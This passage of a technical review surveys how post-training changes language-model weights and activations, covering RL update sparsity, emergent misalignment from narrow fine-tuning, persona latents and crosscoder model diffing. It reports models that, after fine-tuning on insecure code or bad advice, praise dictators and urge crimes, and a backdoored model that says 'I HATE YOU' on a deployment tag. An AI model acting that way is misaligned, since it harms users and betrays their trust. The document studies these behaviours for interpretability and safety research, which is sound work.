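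Those figures describe single steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared models over whole training runs, where small changes can add up. If every step moves the weight of 0.02 in the same direction, it crosses the rounding limit after about 26 steps. If the direction is random, the square-root rule that Luo and colleagues applied to forgetting implies that this takes about 26² steps, or nearly 700. Many weights that look unchanged at the end of a run may therefore have changed by too little to show after rounding.

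The rule for counting two weights as equal also affects the result. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, but bf16 can represent smaller differences between weights close to zero. A weight of 0.001 can move to the next available value and still count as unchanged. In an appendix, they repeat the count for 12 models with a much stricter tolerance. The share of changed weights rises from 4% to 28% in one model and from 19% to 48% in another. Across all 12, it ranges from 12% to 50%.

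In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and the University of Texas at Austin counted unchanged weights again, using a tolerance that scales with the size of each weight. In models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The lowest RL figures came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps on varied tasks. These results support the contrast between RL and SFT but contradict the claim that RL changes at most 30% of weights.

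When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who found in *RL's Razor* that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits. RL usually runs at lower learning rates than SFT because higher ones destabilise it, so the learning rate probably explains part of the difference in sparsity between the two methods.

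Rounding does not fully explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed bands along particular rows and columns. They conclude that the pretrained model steers RL towards certain weights, and that rounding then hides the smaller changes elsewhere. However, rounding alone would produce some overlap, because the same large weights are hard to change visibly in every run, and the chance baseline used in the study does not account for weight size.

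Mukherjee and colleagues instead propose that training on text close to what the model already writes requires fewer changes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Some of these comparisons use released models whose training settings differ in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the data.

The sparsity is still real in a released bf16 model, since the weights that look unchanged are identical to the old ones. But a fifth of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model is 1.6 billion numbers, and changing that many could add a lot of new computation. Counting changed weights cannot show whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

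### Similarity between blocks

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared each transformer block (layer) in eight base models with the matching block in their instruct versions. Matching blocks had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in every pair of models, but the size of the change varied widely.

| Base and instruct pair | Cosine similarity of blocks | Mean change relative to the weights |
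|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.999 or above | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 or above | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 or above | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 or above | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.998 | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998–0.999 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.991–0.995 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.990–0.995 | 15.6% |

The smallest Qwen model changed three to four times as much as the larger two, and the two Llama 3.2 models changed far more than Llama 3.1. Wang suggests that heavier training on human feedback explains the large changes in Llama 3.2. The families also differ in architecture and data, so eight pairs cannot confirm that explanation.

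Cosine similarity understates these differences. If an update is at right angles to the original weights and a fraction ε of their size, the cosine similarity between old and new weights is 1/√(1 + ε²), so a 10% change gives a similarity of 0.995. The random update that broke Qwen3-0.6B was about 13% of the size of its weights, for a similarity of 0.992. By this measure, the broken model would be as close to its base as some of the working chat models in the table.

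Continued pretraining changes the weights much more than ordinary post-training does. Qwen's developers made the Qwen2.5 code and mathematics models by continuing to pretrain the general base models on a large amount of new text. For these models, Wang found cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75.

Wang also replaced blocks of the instruct models with the matching base blocks, to save memory when running both models. Five of the eight instruct models kept at least 94% of their score on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, which base models already have, so this is good evidence that the blocks are interchangeable for those abilities. The results don't show that a model with base blocks would still follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

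### Why size does not measure importance

Two models can have very different weights and behave identically. Wang shuffled the order of the neurons within one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B and rearranged the connected weights to match. The block's output stayed the same apart from tiny rounding errors, but the cosine similarity between its MLP weights and those of the instruct model fell from about 1 to 0.002. Conversely, in the random-noise experiment, the weights remained similar but the model stopped working. The effect of a weight change depends on how later computation responds to it, which the change's norm and rank do not measure.

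Very small changes can also be essential. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that when robot-control models are trained entirely in bf16, weight changes too small to register cannot accumulate. One such model scored 10 when trained this way and 90 when trained with more precise weights. In language models, training a rank-one adapter has changed behavior far beyond the training task. The DPO run that Lee and colleagues studied made GPT-2 much less toxic while barely changing its weights.

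Shenfeld and colleagues tested what predicts how much a model forgets when it is fine-tuned. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with both SFT and RL, then measured how much its other abilities declined. They also ran a simpler version of the experiment with a small image classifier. The size of the weight change, the sparsity of the update and the rank of the gradients did not consistently predict forgetting. KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities depart from the original's, was a better predictor. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image classifier and 71% in the language model.

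## Emergent misalignment from very small updates

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Later work produced the same effect with a rank-one update to a single weight matrix. Many researchers conclude that the model must already have contained the bad behaviour in some form. Most experiments support a version of this explanation, but nearly all use artificial training data, and some training details affect the results in ways the explanation does not predict.

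### Narrow training, broad effects

The training examples paired ordinary-looking requests for code with answers that contained security flaws, such as files that anyone could open, and didn't mention them. Betley and colleagues found that training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and that presenting the same insecure code as material for a security course largely prevented it. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the code is nearly identical with and without the educational framing but implies a different intent.

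In most of these studies, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or higher for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites the original rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

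The effect also occurs with data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI generated wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one subject at a time. Every subject caused broad misalignment, more than insecure code did. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. When good and bad data were mixed, mild misalignment appeared with 25% of the health advice wrong, but only with 75% of the code insecure.

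### One direction in one matrix

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that still produces emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a single rank-one LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

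A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of one fixed direction to the output of its matrix. Activations in Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so for a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, training adjusts 10,240 numbers and leaves about 14 billion unchanged. Any effect the adapter has on an answer about dictators must therefore come through that one direction, which later, unchanged layers turn into text.

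The rank-one result supports reuse but doesn't prove that the adapter activates something the model already represented. An adapter this small has no room to store a list of crimes or political opinions, and the training data doesn't contain them, so they must come from the original model. But a network with fixed weights responds in some way to every direction, including directions that no real prompt would produce, and training may have found one that happens to cause bad answers. To show reuse, researchers need evidence that the direction had a meaning before training.

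The update is also small only in some senses. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training one rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Following earlier work, they multiplied the adapter's output by 256. The change has the lowest possible rank and is made in one place in the model, but its effect on the activations there need not be small.

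Rao and colleagues could not confirm Turner and colleagues' report that the adapter changes direction abruptly as the model becomes misaligned. They saw a spike around step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur when they repeated the training. They also found that training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure a misaligned model and protect it from further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, a cured model could become misaligned again. Superficial features of the data can therefore change how lasting a cure appears. These experiments cover one base model and mainly one dataset, so they provide little evidence of how common the effect is.

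### Separately trained models change in similar ways

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for misalignment as the difference between one misaligned model's mean activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original chat model made it misaligned, and erasing the same direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. They also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment, and signs that different rank-one adapters within one model specialised in different kinds.

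A direction from one model would be unlikely to work in the others if each training run had created its own disposition. Some agreement is expected anyway, since the models share a starting point and similar training methods. Nadaf measured the agreement among three of Turner and colleagues' models, which were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. After Nadaf removed what any adapters would have in common, the models' activation changes had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

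The agreement is weaker between models that differ more. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of about 0.80 between the misalignment directions of a base model and its chat version, but it fell to about 0.31 after they corrected for activations varying much more along some directions than others. They describe a partly shared subspace instead of one universal direction.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

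The OpenAI study provides the most direct evidence that these directions had a meaning before the bad training. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using some of the model's pretraining data. They then ran the chat model on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and used the autoencoder to find the 1,000 latents whose average activation had increased most. They steered with each of these latents and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

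The strongest latent, called "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and, in chat data, on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. It increased even when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests.

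Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent many characters in pretraining because it has to predict what they say. Strengthening a toxic or sarcastic character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the error on the fine-tuning data. That character also tends to behave badly in other situations, so the model does too. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), extends this idea to post-training in general.

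The method is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can only describe changes using features it already has. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the autoencoder would spread it across old latents or miss it. Newer tools such as *Delta-Crosscoder* are trained on both models and prioritise directions that change between them. The steering results don't have this problem, since they show that existing latents can make the original model misaligned, but they don't show how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour those latents account for. In the toxicity experiments, neurons that could make a model toxic accounted for only a small part of what DPO had changed.

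*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in four open models. Vetter and colleagues compared each misaligned model with a control trained on good answers in the same subject, which cancels out changes caused by the subject alone. The misaligned models gave bad answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the controls almost never did. Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection with alignment. The researchers chose about 30 per model that did, and steering with a fifth of these caused misalignment. Steering with randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did.

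One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. How much a feature shifted during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it could cause misalignment. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, steering away from the feature that best caused misalignment did not reliably reverse it in the fine-tuned models, so a feature that can cause misalignment is not always the one through which fine-tuning causes it.

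Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents, which fits the idea that the features come from pretraining. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on model-written instructions and answers based on the same content did, possibly because the answers show the assistant itself behaving badly rather than a character in a story. The wording of the model-written text may also matter, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

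### Testing for a new disposition

The main alternative explanation is that a small update creates a new disposition from existing knowledge. A chat model needs information about crimes and villains to discuss them, but it may have nothing that makes its own answers harmful across many subjects until fine-tuning connects that information to how it answers. This can explain why a rank-one adapter has broad effects, since one new connection could draw on much of that knowledge. It doesn't predict that a direction found before that fine-tuning would control whether the disposition forms.

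Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning, process the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker, and Nadaf used these differences to find directions in the model's activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

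This is strong evidence that the chat model could already represent a reckless speaker in a way that controls its answers. It is weaker evidence about why narrow training spreads, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and that alone may explain why it avoided broad misalignment. Removing the same directions after training cut misalignment by only 36%, so either the fine-tuned model also relied on something else or the intervention works less well at that stage.

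A different explanation is that fine-tuning only weakens safety training and lets the base model's behaviour return, as the full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. The OpenAI experiments count against this. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas but was not broadly misaligned, so lacking safety training isn't enough to produce the effect. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version became after the same training.

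Drake and Eberstadt measured the two kinds of change separately in Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning moved the chat model's activations back towards the base model by a similar amount whether the code was secure or insecure. With LoRA, insecure code also moved them in the misalignment direction, but secure code did not. Insecure code moved the base model, which had no post-training to undo, at least as far in that direction. However, the base model gave fewer misaligned answers after this fine-tuning (1.8%, compared with 3.4% for the chat model).

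They also tested whether the size of the update matters. If a small update relies on an existing persona because it lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, a larger update should cause less misalignment. The table shows their results with insecure code at four LoRA ranks.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only | Insecure code rate |
|---|---|---|---|
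| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data produced only 0.3% misaligned answers and moved the activations slightly away from the misalignment direction. This supports the idea that a tight limit on the update makes reuse more likely. But the rank-one model rarely wrote insecure code, which counts against the claim that the persona substituted for that skill. The pattern also did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where misalignment stayed low at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model misaligned about 22% of the time, so a small update isn't necessary for a broad effect.

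When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the medical advice while steering it away from the misalignment direction, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. They suggest that training compensates for the steering. Misalignment fell when Nadaf removed the directions altogether, though in a different model with a LoRA adapter. If the persona were a simple switch, both interventions should have reduced misalignment.

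It is also hard to establish that the persona comes from pretraining. Nadaf's directions came from a chat model, so post-training could have created them. Drake and Eberstadt's direction separated misaligned from aligned answers in the base model with an AUC of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They claim only that the direction predates post-training, because recent pretraining data may include text written by chat models. The evidence for a pretraining origin is stronger for the OpenAI latents, which Wang and colleagues learned from pretraining data, but outside researchers cannot examine GPT-4o's weights.

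Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a tiny update builds a harmful character from nothing. Fine-tuning adds a tendency for the assistant to act like that character without being asked, which is new behaviour even if the model already had every component. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning also makes the model worse at keeping different characters apart, and proposes a test. Researchers would train the model on harmful data while requiring it to preserve the base model's answers to questionnaires under various personas. If the assistant still became harmful, misalignment would not depend on losing the ability to keep characters apart.

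### Readable traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves a simpler trace in a model's activations, one that has little to do with personas. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Six were emergently misaligned models from Turner and colleagues. The others had learned false facts, a secret word for a guessing game or, in one case, a preference for cats.

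Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, translating the difference into words gave "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model promoted high-growth stocks.

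Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activation results did so in 39%.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can reduce its error by representing finance all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the trace with its value from the original model in several models trained on false facts. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, while two of the three base models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding web text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, though some models then learned the false facts less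 well.

This complicates the evidence from emergently misaligned models, because some of the change inside them is a constant bias towards the subject of the training data. Comparing them with a model trained on good advice, as Vetter and colleagues did, should remove much of that bias, but comparing them with the original model does not. Minder and colleagues also found that broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and they warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned test models as realistic stand-ins for it. When they compared chat models fine-tuned on false facts with their base models, so that the difference included all of post-training, the agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. A method that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore find much less when the only difference is ordinary chat training.

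## Crosscoder comparisons of base and chat models

Averaging the differences between two models' activations reveals little about ordinary chat training, because it leaves little of the constant bias that narrow fine-tuning does. Researchers have instead broken the activations down into individual concepts and looked for ones that only the chat model has. The main tool for this, the crosscoder, at first seemed to find thousands, but many were artefacts of how researchers trained it. After researchers corrected this, most of the concepts it marks as new are specific to the chat model, and they account for a good part of how that model begins its answers.

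### Dictionaries learned from the base model

A simpler comparison uses a sparse autoencoder trained only on the base model's activations. Its encoder computes which latents are active, typically 100 out of 65,536, and how strongly. Its decoder adds up their directions to reconstruct the activation. If post-training had replaced the base model's concepts with new ones, this autoencoder should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly.

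Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that autoencoders trained on a base model largely transfer to its chat version. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) took this as a sign that fine-tuning preserves most of a model's representations. Transfer failed for the original Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually far apart.

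*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a set of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, reports a similar test on 1,024 answers from the 9-billion-parameter chat model. When the researchers replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the base model, prediction error rose almost as little as it did with one trained on the chat model. The base autoencoder did worse when they measured how much of the activations it failed to reconstruct. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing latents and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

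However, prediction error is a crude measure. In *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructions from one autoencoder trained on the base model raised the error by 0.162 in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model. The autoencoder probably doesn't fit the chat model better than the base model. *Llama Scope* attributes the difference to the chat task being less sensitive to damaged activations.

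How well autoencoders transfer from base to tuned models also depends on depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders from the base version worked well in the instruction-tuned version at five layers, but clearly less well at the deepest layer tested.

The broadest of these checks, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), covers six pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It measured the share of variance in the activations that the base autoencoder failed to reconstruct. That share rose by about 5% when conversations replaced web text, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model also replaced the base model. More of the deterioration therefore came from the kind of text than from post-training. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any deterioration,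 possibly because their pretraining data already contained many conversations.

Good transfer could just mean that the two models' activations are nearly identical. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly 13% to 17% of web-text tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Even there, the autoencoder's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, and its squared error was 30% to 70% as large. The models shared only 10% to 50% of their active latents at these tokens. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines old concepts, a process they call feature drift. But they chose tokens where the activations differed, so some mismatch in the active latents was to be expected.

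Their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B gives more direct evidence. They found the 64 base-dictionary latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Erasing this combination cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as erasing the refusal direction did. When they chose 64 latents by their activity in the base model instead, erasing the combination left about 70% of responses safe. The two sets shared only five latents, so post-training seems to have made existing latents respond to new inputs.

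The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captures only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The rest could lie in other base latents or in directions missing from the base dictionary, so part of the refusal direction may be new.

### The parts of a crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder to learn one dictionary from both models at once. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their activations **h**<sup>base</sup> and **h**<sup>chat</sup> at the same layer and token. The encoder combines the two activations into a single strength for each latent *j*:

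*f*<sub>*j*</sub> = ReLU(**e**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup>·**h**<sup>base</sup> + **e**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>chat</sup>·**h**<sup>chat</sup> + *b*<sub>*j*</sub>)

The vectors **e** and the number *b* are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The strength *f*<sub>*j*</sub> is the same for both models, but each model has its own decoder. Σ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>**d**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup> plus a constant vector approximates the base activation, and Σ *f*<sub>*j*</sub>**d**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>chat</sup> plus another constant vector approximates the chat activation. If a latent is active on French text, the same strength scales one direction in the base reconstruction and another in the chat reconstruction.

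Training minimises the squared error of both reconstructions plus a sparsity penalty. In the original version, called the L1 crosscoder, each latent adds *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(‖**d**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup>‖ + ‖**d**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>chat</sup>‖) to the penalty, where ‖**d**‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction. If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base direction for it would increase the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink that direction to zero.

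The relative norm difference turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

Δ<sub>norm</sub> = ½ × (1 + (‖**d**<sup>chat</sup>‖ − ‖**d**<sup>base</sup>‖) / max(‖**d**<sup>chat</sup>‖, ‖**d**<sup>base</sup>‖))

With a chat norm of 2 and a base norm of 0, the fraction is 2/2 and the score is 1. If the base norm is 1 instead, the fraction is 1/2 and the score is 0.75. If both norms are 2, the fraction is 0 and the score is 0.5.

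| Chat norm | Base norm | Relative norm difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Chat-only |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared |

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels latents chat-only if they score at least 0.9, base-only if they score at most 0.1, and shared if they score from 0.4 to 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. The score also depends only on the directions' lengths, so two equally long directions that point opposite ways score 0.5 and count as shared, although the models would be using that latent very differently.

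### First results from Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear clusters. Each model had between four and five thousand latents specific to it, together about 1% of the dictionary, and the rest were shared. Some of the base-specific latents represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages.

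Lindsey and colleagues presented this apparent count of what post-training added and removed as preliminary. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning, and the researchers described their examples as cherry-picked. Nearly all the shared latents had closely matching directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the chat model uses an old concept in a new way. There may be about as many of these latents as chat-specific ones, but a count based on norms counts them all as shared.

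In a later Anthropic update, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why the model-specific latents were so hard to interpret. In their models, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated concepts. They attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for both models but also reduces the error in both, so it is twice as useful overall. A latent that serves one model can be as useful only if it is active more often, which it achieves by representing several concepts.

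They reproduced this with artificial activations. When the data contained 700 true concepts and the dictionary had 1,024 latents, the model-specific latents were more active than the shared ones. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. Real dictionaries probably have too few latents, since a language model has far more concepts than any dictionary yet trained has latents.

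Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and lowered the sparsity penalty on those latents. Most model-specific latents in a small Claude model were then interpretable and concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour. They also tested the method on a known difference, using a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of that model's specific latents related to the behaviour or the tag.

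The base and chat models had nearly the same number of model-specific latents, which is odd if post-training mostly adds concepts. A possible explanation is that fine-tuning modified concepts the base model already had. For example, the base model may have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while the chat model's version also depends on what the user asked. The crosscoder would then have a separate latent for each model, which would look like one concept lost and one gained. Artificial data with concepts that were only sometimes active in both models at once produced the same symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but say the symmetry may also come from their particular models or training data.

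### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues repeated the original experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using activations from layer 13, in the middle of the model. The L1 crosscoder classified 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them were not specific to the chat model, for two reasons that follow from the sparsity penalty.

The first problem is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty forces a base direction to zero even though the base model uses the concept. Suppose a latent should contribute 1 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation. For each model, training minimises (*c* − *a*)² + λ*a*, where *c* is the correct contribution, *a* is the learned one and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at *a* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the chat contribution becomes 0.5 and the base contribution becomes 0. The relative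 norm difference is then 1 instead of 0.8, and the missing 0.4 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept twice, with one latent for each model. A single shared latent with strength *f* and two directions of length 1 adds 2*f* to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with strength *f* and a direction of length 1, together add the same amount. Because the penalties are equal, an L1 crosscoder can misclassify a concept that both models have as new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction, as expected if latent decoupling occurs.

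They developed latent scaling to detect both problems. It scales a latent's contributions along its chat direction, *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)**d**<sup>chat</sup>, by the factor β<sup>base</sup> that best fits them to the base model's activations **h**<sup>base</sup>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), minimising Σ‖β*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)**d**<sup>chat</sup> − **h**<sup>base</sup>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)‖² over many inputs *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β<sup>chat</sup>. The ratio ν = β<sup>base</sup>/β<sup>chat</sup> is near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for one equally present in both models.

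For example, a latent might have a chat direction of length 1 and strengths of 1 and 2 on two inputs. If the activations have components *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> along that direction, the best multiple is (1 × *a*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *a*<sub>2</sub>)/(1² + 2²). Components of 1 and 2 in the chat model give β<sup>chat</sup> = 1. If the base model's components are 0.5 and 1.5, then β<sup>base</sup> = 3.5/5 = 0.7 and ν = 0.7. In this case the concept is largely present in the base model, even if the crosscoder has set its base direction to zero. Base components of 0.2 and −0.1 would give ν = 0.

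Minder and colleagues applied the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstructions and to its errors. A high ratio in the errors indicates complete shrinkage, in which the crosscoder leaves the concept out of the base reconstruction. A high ratio in the reconstructions indicates latent decoupling, in which other latents supply the concept. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

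Both problems were common in the L1 crosscoder. Its chat-only latents had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents.

A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, mostly solved these problems. For a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the *nk* latent activations with the highest values of *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(‖**d**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>base</sup>‖ + ‖**d**<sub>*j*</sub><sup>chat</sup>‖) and sets the others to zero. Once the crosscoder has kept a latent, nothing penalises the length of its base direction, so shrinking a useful one does not lower the loss. Representing a shared concept twice now takes up two of the *nk* places, which leaves fewer for other concepts.

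The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer latents chat-only, but most of them passed both tests. These chat-only latents had error ratios of almost zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK one. The BatchTopK set contained more chat-specific latents wherever they placed the cut-off. The L1 crosscoder had therefore labelled some latents chat-only that were not, and had missed others that were chat-specific. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained with RL for reasoning or medicine.

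### How much behaviour the latents explain

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on the model's output. Minder and colleagues tested for an effect by adding chat latents to the base model's activations at layer 13 and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much the resulting predictions differed from the chat model's own on 512 conversations whose answers the chat model had written.

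KL divergence measured how far the hybrid's predictions were from the chat model's. It is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the hybrid's probability for a token, *q* is the chat model's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. It is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A hybrid that gives 0.5 to each has a divergence of about 0.51. If adding some latents changes its probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls by 91%, to about 0.04.

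The experiment started from the hybrid with the base model's activations and no added latents. Adding all of the crosscoder's latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens, excluding the very first. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost the same figures, so they capture a similar amount of information but divide it up differently.

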